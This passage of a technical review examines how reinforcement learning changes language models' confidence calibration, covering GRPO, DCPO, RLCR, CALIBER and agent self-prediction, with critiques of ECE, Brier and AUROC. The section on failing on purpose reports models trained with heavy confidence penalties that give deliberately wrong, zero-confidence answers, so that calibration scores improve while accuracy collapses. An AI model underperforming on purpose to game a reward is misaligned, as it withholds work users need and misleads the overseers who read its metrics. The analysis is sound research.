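The mismatch noted earlier appears on every benchmark for the trained model's token probabilities, with PCE higher than the ECE that should be its upper limit. Averaging over repeated runs can't explain this, because the limit applies to each run. Neither the paper's appendix nor the README of the published code, icip-cas' *DCPO*, gives another formula. The README only names a script that computes the metric.

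The explanation suggested earlier, that PCE is divided by only the number of answers in overconfident bins, doesn't fit the untrained model. Its PCE on AIME 2024 was 0.431, below its ECE of 0.461. Under that formula, its confidence in the underconfident bins would have to be too low by more than 0.461 on average, which is hard to believe of a model that was right 27.5% of the time and usually very confident.

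The ECE values also look inconsistent with the paper's training curve, which shows mean confidence rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. At a mean confidence of 0.98, that gap would be 0.555 on AIME 2024 and 0.376 on average over the five benchmarks, but the reported ECE values are 0.370 and 0.263. Either the training curve and the results table use different confidences or different answers, or the ECE values also don't follow the printed formula. The paper's definition of confidence, the product of all the token probabilities in a response, is also doubtful, because that product would normally be close to zero for a worked solution of several hundred tokens.

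Accuracy and AUROC use no bins, so the binning and its weights don't affect those results. If the same script computed PCE before and after training, its consistent rise is some evidence that token probabilities became more overconfident, though the size of the rise means little. But with stated confidence, PCE fell on all five benchmarks, so the direction of the change depends on how one obtains the confidence. Subtracting PCE from ECE to find the underconfident part would be meaningless. A Brier score would have helped, but it appears only in the appendix's list of metrics and not in the main results tables.

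### Code and other models

The ranking result did not hold for programming. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on coding problems and tested it on three benchmarks. As in mathematics, average accuracy rose, from 44.2% to 51.4%, and ECE fell, from 0.339 to 0.287. PCE rose slightly, from 0.314 to 0.339, but AUROC improved on all three benchmarks, from 0.698 to 0.767 on average. Correctness-only training therefore doesn't always make a model's confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

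An appendix reports the same mathematics experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. ECE improved in nine of ten comparisons, and accuracy rose in all ten. The Llama model's average ECE was still 0.550 after training, because it was right only 14% of the time. The appendix gives no AUROC for these models, so we can't tell whether the ranking of their answers changed.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found a smaller change after training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on seven tasks, including news classification, arithmetic and trivia. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label or, for free-form answers, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. In both cases, the probabilities were rescaled so that the available options summed to 1. Average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.6%, ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135, and AUROC barely changed (0.806 to 0.809).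 These averages don't support the abstract's statement that GRPO "degraded confidence reliability".

The average AUROC stayed steady overall, but it fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on the four classification tasks and rose from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three tasks where the model judged its own answers. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the model had practised judging answers. The experiment is therefore an imperfect test of training that ignores self-assessment.

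Xie and colleagues attribute the ECE improvement to the rise in accuracy, and on most tasks the two changes are similar in size. On trivia questions answered without reference documents, however, accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869, so the confidences themselves must have improved.

The same training data gave much better results with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers by minimizing log loss. ECE fell to 0.034, AUROC rose to 0.879, and accuracy was 82.0%. Because the data included judgments of correctness, log loss directly rewarded accurate probabilities for those judgments.

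*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* also reports that supervised fine-tuning gave better calibration than a correctness reward, which improved task performance more but produced extremely overconfident models. It attributes the overconfidence to measuring confidence from the tokens that state the decision. The model has already reached the decision in its reasoning and these tokens only copy it, so their probability is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was right. This may also be why step-by-step reasoning harmed the calibration of the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

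### Why a reward for correctness might raise confidence

One of Ma and colleagues' two theoretical arguments is about which probability distributions maximize the reward. The expected reward is the total probability that the model puts on correct responses, so a model can get the maximum by giving a single correct response a probability of 1. They state in the main text that every optimal solution has this form, but the proof in their appendix shows that any way of dividing all the probability among correct responses is equally good.

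The other argument is that raising accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Consider all the answers a model might give to one question. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence in the answer. Accuracy is the mean of R. The argument compares the direction of training that raises accuracy fastest with the direction that lowers a calibration loss fastest. Their inner product, which is negative when the two directions conflict, comes out as

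−(slope of the loss as mean confidence rises) × Cov(R, φ).

This is negative if the model is overconfident on the question, so that raising its mean confidence makes the loss worse, and if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so that the covariance is positive. The paper assumes the covariance is positive and doesn't measure it.

A more serious weakness is that the derivation holds accuracy fixed inside the calibration loss, even though training raises it. By the same formulas, a small step towards higher accuracy raises accuracy in proportion to Var(R) and mean confidence in proportion to Cov(R, φ). As in Yates's split, the covariance is Var(R) times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference can't exceed 1, so mean confidence rises no faster than accuracy, and the overconfidence gap shrinks or stays the same. The derivation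 also treats each answer's confidence as fixed, but training changes the token probabilities it comes from.

The argument therefore doesn't explain why training only for correctness would make a model more overconfident. It is more useful for explaining what happens when one reward covers both correctness and calibration. If training lowers average confidence by making confident answers less likely, and confident answers are more often right, accuracy falls.

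### Separating the answer from the confidence

Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), keeps the correctness reward for the answer and adds a separate reward for the confidence, with each applied only to its own tokens. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then a number. The reward for the number is

The score is −|confidence − target|. The target is the average of the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 otherwise) and the share of the group's answers that are right.

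On the mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO, and ECE was 0.128. AUROC for stated confidence was 0.861 on MATH-500, 0.914 on AIME 2024 and 0.951 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.475, 0.556 and 0.568 for the GRPO model. On the coding benchmarks, average accuracy was again nearly identical to GRPO's, while ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.175 and AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.852. The model could therefore still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but needed an incentive to report the difference.

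Keeping the two rewards separate seems to help both accuracy and calibration. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. When they used only the group's accuracy as the target, accuracy stayed at 60.5% but ECE was 0.209. When they used only the individual answer's correctness, ECE was 0.138 but accuracy fell to 58.7%.

The paper also claims to prove that decoupled training leads to the correct confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule and the reward above isn't one. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts succeed. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model's expected distance from the target is 0.15 if it states 0.85 and 0.21 if it states 0.70, so the reward favours overstating confidence. The method still helps in practice, as its good measured results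 show.

Ma and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token probabilities. It reached an AUROC of only 0.575, and they conclude that corrections after training are insufficient. But the original token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749, and temperature scaling would have left their order, and therefore their AUROC, unchanged. The poor result may be due more to this network than to a limit on what corrections after training can achieve.

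### How dividing by the standard deviation creates overconfidence

GRPO's own calculations can also cause overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that involve chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what happened, rather than correctness alone. This reward is a proper score, so training on it should have produced calibrated probabilities.

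The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. For each category, a minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The experiment compared GRPO with a version that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. A second experiment repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The accuracy figures in the table count predictions above 0.5 as "yes".

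| Measure | Synthetic data: with division | Without | Gene experiments: with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ECE | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, the model trained using GRPO with division ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5. Accuracy was unaffected because each prediction stayed on the correct side of 0.5. AUROC fell because a category with a rate of 0.55 received the same prediction as one with a rate of 0.95.

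This happens because the predictions in a group share one outcome. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 0.7 and the model's predictions cluster around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effect of stating 0.75 instead of 0.70 is as follows.

1. If the outcome is "yes", the bolder prediction gains ln(0.75/0.70) = 0.069. If it is "no", it loses ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.182.
2. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.069 − 0.3 × 0.182 = −0.006. The bolder prediction is slightly worse on average, as it should be under a proper score.
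3. The rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about 0.05/0.70 = 0.071 after a "yes" and 0.05/0.30 = 0.167 after a "no", because the logarithm is steeper for smaller probabilities.
4. Dividing by these numbers turns the gain into 0.97 and the loss into 1.09. The weighted average is now 0.7 × 0.97 − 0.3 × 1.09 = +0.35, so training favours the bolder prediction.

The division shrinks the large penalty for a "no" more than the small gain for a "yes". For tightly clustered predictions, the average push on them is then proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the true chance of a "yes". When q is above one half, this push is positive whatever the model currently predicts, so the predictions rise to the highest value available. The distance penalty |p − y| causes the same problem.

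Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the bias by simulation. It was negligible when predictions were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, appeared as predictions concentrated near the true value, and grew as they became more extreme. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the standard deviation were also well calibrated, with ECE of at most 0.005 on the synthetic data in the main comparison and at most 0.040 on the gene data. The gene comparison puts GRPO at some disadvantage, because the researchers tested it at the stopping point that was best for the other methods, long after GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall.

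This mechanism can't explain why Qwen3-8B's confidence rises under correctness-only training. The reward in that training is 0 or 1, so dividing by σ multiplies the advantages of all answers to a question by the same positive number. This changes how much each question counts but doesn't favor more extreme confidence. The bias appears only when the reward depends on the model's stated probability.

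## Experiments that train models to report their confidence

Training that rewards only correctness ignores the model's stated confidence. One remedy is to reward the confidence too, using a proper score. But the model also writes the answers it is grading, so it can change whether they are correct. Some rewards therefore train it to give wrong answers on purpose, because it can easily predict that those answers will be wrong.

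### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which pays for correctness and subtracts the Brier penalty. With y for the answer's label, as before, and c for the stated confidence,

reward = y − (c − y)².

Let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected Brier penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

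p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and the maximum is p². An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets exactly 0. Since p² is positive whenever p is above 0, a model that reports c = p gets a higher expected reward for an answer that might be right than for one that is certain to be wrong, and the reward rises with p.

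Log loss doesn't work the same way. If it replaces the Brier penalty, the best expected reward is p − H(p), where H is the entropy defined earlier. This is negative for p below about 0.65, so a model with a 60% chance of success would do better by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores can replace the Brier score if their penalties are bounded, but the log loss penalty is unbounded.

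They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B with a modified form of GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from some of the questions, so that some had no answer in the text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and then its confidence as a number. The table also gives averages over six tests that the model didn't train on, which cover trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

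| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

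The correctness-only results repeat the pattern Ma and colleagues found. On HotpotQA, ECE and the Brier score improved while AUROC fell to chance. ECE and the Brier score both ended at 0.37, which is also the model's error rate. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 would get exactly these figures. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed, so no accuracy gain offset the extra confidence, and both scores got worse.

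RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point but improved every confidence measure. The improvement on the other tests is more impressive, because the model had to judge answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different answers. Only one can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions.

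RLCR compared less favorably on mathematics. RLCR and the separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the finished solution, both had an ECE of 0.10. But the classifier was much better at picking out wrong solutions, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR, a difference not reflected in ECE. A version of RLCR that began with 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC and had the best calibration on tasks outside mathematics. However, its accuracy on those tasks was only 43.8%, against 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

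Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

RLCR gives every token in a response credit for the combined reward, so a good confidence estimate can reinforce a bad solution. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution and the confidence estimate separate credit, as DCPO does. The method compares confidence rewards for correct solutions only with those for other correct solutions, and does the same for incorrect ones. It performed about as well as RLCR in accuracy and ECE, so the separation doesn't seem essential with a Brier reward. However,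 the paper found that ordinary GRPO could perform badly when the confidence reward was based on log loss.

### When failing on purpose pays

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with a range of rewards, including some that should encourage deliberate failure. This doesn't require any intention, because training makes whatever earns more reward more likely. The next table gives the best expected reward for a model that tries to answer and reports its true chance of success. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all of these rewards, so a negative number means that failing earns more reward than trying.

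| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Log loss alone | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

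When the reward is only the Brier penalty or log loss, a model that tries to answer correctly scores worse on average than one that gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, unless success is certain. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four sets of questions with these two rewards, and accuracy fell to nearly zero every time. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, accuracy was 0.0001, compared with 0.674 after correctness-only training. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

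This model's ECE was about 0.005, far better than the correctness-only model's 0.317. That 0.005 was an artifact of the researchers converting a stated confidence of 0 into 0.5/101. The Brier score was 0.0002 or lower. The model was almost perfectly calibrated by both metrics because its answers were all wrong and it gave them almost no confidence.

Adding a reward for correctness removes this problem only if the confidence penalty isn't too heavy. With a weight of k on the Brier penalty, the best expected reward is

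p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp).

For k = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model trained with the doubled penalty therefore gains by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. For k up to 1, the expression is never negative.

Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a right answer given with confidence c earns f(c), a wrong one earns g(c), and the pair is a proper score. The best expected reward then changes with p, the probability of being right, at the rate f(p) − g(p). Raising p therefore never lowers that reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this condition only needs checking near a confidence of 0. There, f − g is 1 − k for the Brier penalty. For log loss, it falls without limit as confidence approaches 0, so the condition holds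 only with a small weight and a floor on the confidence. With a weight of about 0.19 and a floor near 0.005, accuracy on one reading test was 0.419, close to the 0.420 after correctness-only training.

### Better confidence scores for a worse model

Doubling the penalty makes the metrics disagree in a way that is harder to spot than when a model is always wrong. Tan and colleagues used their own version of the modified HotpotQA, in which "easy" questions keep both paragraphs needed for the answer, "medium" questions lose one and "hard" questions lose both. The table compares Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with penalty weights of 1 and 2.

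| Measure | Easy questions: weight 1 | Weight 2 | All questions: weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.632 | 0.530 | 0.417 | 0.286 |
| ECE | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Brier score | 0.224 | 0.175 | 0.204 | 0.119 |
| AUROC | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.890 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.408 | 0.355 | 0.213 | 0.168 |

On the easy questions, the model trained with the doubled penalty got ten percentage points fewer right but scored better on ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Its accuracy fell more where success was less likely, as the formula predicts. Compared with the model trained with a weight of 1, its accuracy was 16% lower on easy questions, 44% lower on medium ones and 53% lower on hard ones.

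An example shows why every measure moves in the wrong direction. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time on 60 questions and 30% of the time on 40 harder ones. It can try all 100, or give wrong answers to the 40 harder ones with a confidence of 0.

| Measure | Tries every question | Fails the 40 harder ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.096 |
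| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.154 |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.885 |
| Errors at 0.80 or above | 12 | 12 |
| Average reward, weight 1 | 0.420 | 0.384 |
| Average reward, weight 2 | 0.240 | 0.288 |

Each deliberate failure adds nothing to the Brier score, and it ranks below every right answer, which raises AUROC. Splitting the Brier score into its components doesn't reveal the problem either, because a group of answers with 0% accuracy greatly increases resolution. The number of confident errors doesn't change. A user who accepts only answers with at least 0.5 confidence receives the same 60 answers in both cases, and so gains nothing from the better scores.

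The same thing happened in the real experiment. On the easy questions, the model with the doubled penalty had a slightly higher uncertainty term (0.249 against 0.233), so its lower Brier score must have come from higher resolution or better reliability. Subtracting the log loss from correctness had a larger effect. Across all the questions, AUROC reached 0.968 and the Brier score 0.042, while accuracy was 9.5%.

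Only the measures that include accuracy identify the better model. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average RLCR reward, ranks the two models correctly in both experiments. But because it combines two goals, a large enough gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

Whether giving up is a failure depends on the question. The hard questions are missing both relevant paragraphs, and many users would prefer "not enough information" to a guess. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards don't establish which response is better. Giving up on the easy questions is stronger evidence of harm because the text contains everything needed to answer them.

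### When the incentive doesn't show in the results

Training does not always produce what the reward formulas favor. The doubled penalty did not reduce accuracy on BigMath (0.671, against 0.668 without it) or on the unmodified HotpotQA (0.651 against 0.650). On DeepMath-103K, a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell to 0.0002.

The model's initial accuracy may explain part of this. Before reinforcement learning, it was right on 16% of the DeepMath problems and on no more than 20% in any difficulty group, so giving up would have increased its reward almost everywhere. On the easiest BigMath problems, it was already right 45% of the time. But the doubled penalty also did no harm on the hardest third of BigMath, where the model was right only about 32% of the time even after training. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the problem appears.

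Accuracy was also lower with the doubled penalty when the researchers repeated the modified HotpotQA experiment with other models. Qwen3-4B scored 0.370 with the doubled penalty and 0.417 with the single one, while Google's Gemma 4 E2B scored 0.298 and 0.419. Subtracting an unscaled log loss did not harm Gemma, although it is the worse reward in theory. The researchers also had another language model count how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer.

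| Qwen3-4B: share of responses that declined | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 12% | 27% |
| Correctness-only training | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| Weight 1 (RLCR) | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| Weight 2 | 3% | 32% | 53% |

Correctness-only training nearly eliminated refusals, while RLCR left them unchanged. This fits RLCR's expected reward of p², where p is the chance of answering correctly. Trying a question with a 20% chance of success earns an expected reward of 0.20 under correctness-only training but only 0.04 under RLCR, so RLCR gives a weak incentive to try hard questions. Accuracy on the hard questions was 0.189 with RLCR and 0.213 with correctness-only training.

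One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove to be safe gives an even weaker incentive. For stated confidence c, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This punishes overconfidence heavily, and an attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of only about 0.02. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an accuracy of 0.264 with this reward and 0.406 with the RLCR reward. The less accurate model again had the better ECE (0.027 against 0.047) and Brier score (0.185 against 0.224).

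This time, splitting the Brier score does show why it improved. The uncertainty term fell from 0.241 to 0.194, which is more than the Brier score itself improved. Resolution minus reliability dropped from 0.018 to 0.009, and AUROC fell too. So a fall in accuracy can improve the Brier score either by making outcomes more uniform, which lowers the uncertainty term, or by creating a group of guaranteed failures, which counts as resolution.

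### Agents that predict their own success

For an agent, a model that takes a series of actions, the useful confidence is often the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task during training, and the reward combined success with a Brier penalty that compared every stated confidence with the outcome of its attempt. Four versions of the reward also included a small term that spread the confidences out or kept them away from 0 and 1. A control version rewarded success and a correctly formatted confidence but ignored whether the confidence was accurate.

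ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but hardly changed in the control (0.429). Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts take more steps.

A constant confidence of 0.057 would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, down from 0.250 before training, so an agent that couldn't tell one step from another could have achieved nearly all of that drop. The trained agents did slightly better than a constant in the first three steps of each attempt, where the success rate was 20%. They scored 0.137 to 0.157 on those steps, and a constant would have scored 0.161.

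AUROC is better evidence of what the agent learned, but it can also mislead. Over all steps, a formula that used only the step number scored higher than the untrained agent and at least as high as every trained one, because late steps come mostly from failed attempts. Hathidara therefore focused on the early steps and separated the ability to recognize which tasks are hard from the ability to recognize which attempts at the same task are going badly.

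| AUROC for | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| All early steps together (first three) | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| The first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Different tasks, early steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, early steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Across all early steps combined, the four versions gained between 0.048 and 0.101, and all four 95% intervals were above zero. The control gained 0.019, with an interval that included zero. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share of successes rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

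The gain came mainly from the agent recognizing hard tasks sooner. Before training, its confidence was almost uninformative on the first step and separated easy tasks from hard ones only after some feedback. After training, its confidence separated them from the start. Hathidara had chosen in advance, as the main test, whether the agent became better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It did not measurably improve, but the test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the same training improved the comparison of attempts by 0.070 over the first three steps, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.130.

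These confidences could help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but they are much less useful for deciding when to stop an attempt that is going wrong. High confidence also calls for caution, because the trained agents were overconfident in their most confident range, and among the top tenth of early steps by confidence, a higher value didn't reliably mean a higher success rate. The large improvement in ECE doesn't reveal either problem.

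Hathidara also compared six confidence rewards on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.820 to 0.882, with overlapping intervals. The distance penalty |c − y|, which isn't a proper scoring rule, reached 0.839. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so these results don't show that the confidences were calibrated.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

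*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. The first confidence can reflect only how hard the question is, so the model is trained to match it to the share of sampled answers that are right. The second is trained to match whether this particular answer is right. Both rewards use squared error and are added to a reward for correctness.

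The early confidence has the same target for every sampled answer to a question, so its rewards differ little within a group and give GRPO little to learn from. When the researchers trained everything together, the early confidences collapsed to a handful of values. They fixed this by first training the early confidence alone, for 400 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

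The comparison used the same training data and algorithm for every method, and it used simplified versions of earlier methods. The results below are for mathematics problems with numerical answers. For CALIBER, they use the later confidence.

| Method | 7B: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | 30B: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only training | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.833 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
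| RLCR | 0.786 | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.826 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.801 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.780 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

The 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, nearly the best in the table, and an AUROC of 0.508, nearly the worst. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly its uncertainty term, 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142. Training had in effect produced the constant-confidence model from the earlier examples.

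CALIBER's advantage over RLCR is clear for the smaller model, but for the larger one, the ECE values of 0.022 and 0.029 are too close to rank. The test had 1,000 problems with three answers each, and even a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.018 on 3,000 independent answers in ten equally full bins. The researchers also used ECE and AUROC on these same problems to choose which stage of training to report, which makes every method look better than it is. RLCR's better Brier score reflects its slightly higher accuracy, since the two methods are about equal after subtracting the uncertainty term.

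The tests on other subjects give CALIBER stronger support, because the researchers kept the version they had already chosen. To check whether matching each confidence to its own target mattered, Finlay and colleagues trained models with the two targets swapped. On the mathematics problems, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER for the small model (0.024 against 0.028) and a much higher one for the large model (0.087 against 0.022). On three sets of questions from other subjects, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both sizes. Seeing its own answer helped the small model slightly. Its confidence on these questions rose by an average of 5 percentage points between the early and late estimates when the answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

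Models trained on mathematics were still badly overconfident about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the small CALIBER model was right only 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.296. With accuracy that low, nearly all of the calibration error must be overconfidence. This ECE was far better than RLCR's 0.546 and the 0.789 from correctness-only training. But the model's Brier score was 0.163, worse than the score of about 0.048 it would have got by always reporting a confidence of 0.05.

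## Comparisons between models that differ in accuracy

People also use calibration scores to choose between models, and two models can differ in accuracy far more than one model does before and after training. If several models all assign 100% confidence to every answer, the most accurate has the best ECE, even though their confidence scores don't help identify wrong answers. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, researchers at Fudan University and the University of Cambridge tried to remove the advantage of higher accuracy, which often changed how two models ranked. But their main method can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

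### How often the rankings changed

The researchers compared eight pairs of open models. Three pairs matched a small model with a larger one from the same family, using Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five pairs compared two settings of the same model, with step-by-step "thinking" on or off for three sizes of Qwen3 and high or low for both sizes of GPT-OSS. The questions came from FreshQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge, and from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and LiveBench, which test reasoning. Each set had between 198 and 2,841 questions. The researchers measured confidence by the model's stated confidence, by P(True), or by agreement among ten samples.

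Across the 40 combinations of model pair and question set, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, and the difference in ECE tended to be larger when the difference in accuracy was larger.

Some of this is arithmetic. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose two such models have the same mean confidence on right answers, m₁, and the same mean confidence on wrong ones, m₀. If one is more accurate by d, its ECE is lower by

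d(1 − m₁ + m₀).

With m₁ = 0.9 and m₀ = 0.8, ten extra points of accuracy lower ECE by 0.09.

The researchers controlled for accuracy in three ways. Matching keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong (a median of 78%), so the two have equal accuracy on those questions. Reweighting keeps every question but weights the more accurate model's answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If the more accurate model has accuracy a and the other has accuracy b, each right answer from the more accurate model gets a weight of b/a and each wrong one gets (1 − b)/(1 − a). In the third method, each model rates both models' answers, so the two judge the same items with the same labels.

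The methods can disagree, as they did for the confidence that the two Qwen2.5 models stated on TriviaQA.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| ECE, own answers | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| ECE after reweighting | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| ECE on matched questions | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| ECE on shared answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model is clearly better on its own answers and on the shared ones, clearly worse after reweighting, and about equal to the smaller model on matched questions.

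In comparisons between small and large models, controlling for accuracy reversed the calibration ranking in up to 53% of cases (8 of 15), depending on the control, the metric and the source of the confidence scores. In comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes, the rate reached 65% when confidence was measured by sample agreement and shared answers were the control. These are the highest rates, they come from small groups of comparisons, and some settings had no reversals.

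There are 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence method. In 71.7% of these cases, at least one of the three controls reversed the ranking by ECE. That share is high partly because a reversal by any one control counts, and partly because many of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Resampling the questions showed a clear reversal in 25.8% of cases, meaning that the 95% interval for the gap was entirely on one side of zero before the control and entirely on the other side after it. For the Brier score, 70.0% of cases had some reversal and 37.5% had a clear one.

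### A calibrated model can fail the test

The paper recommends reweighting as the default. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.15.

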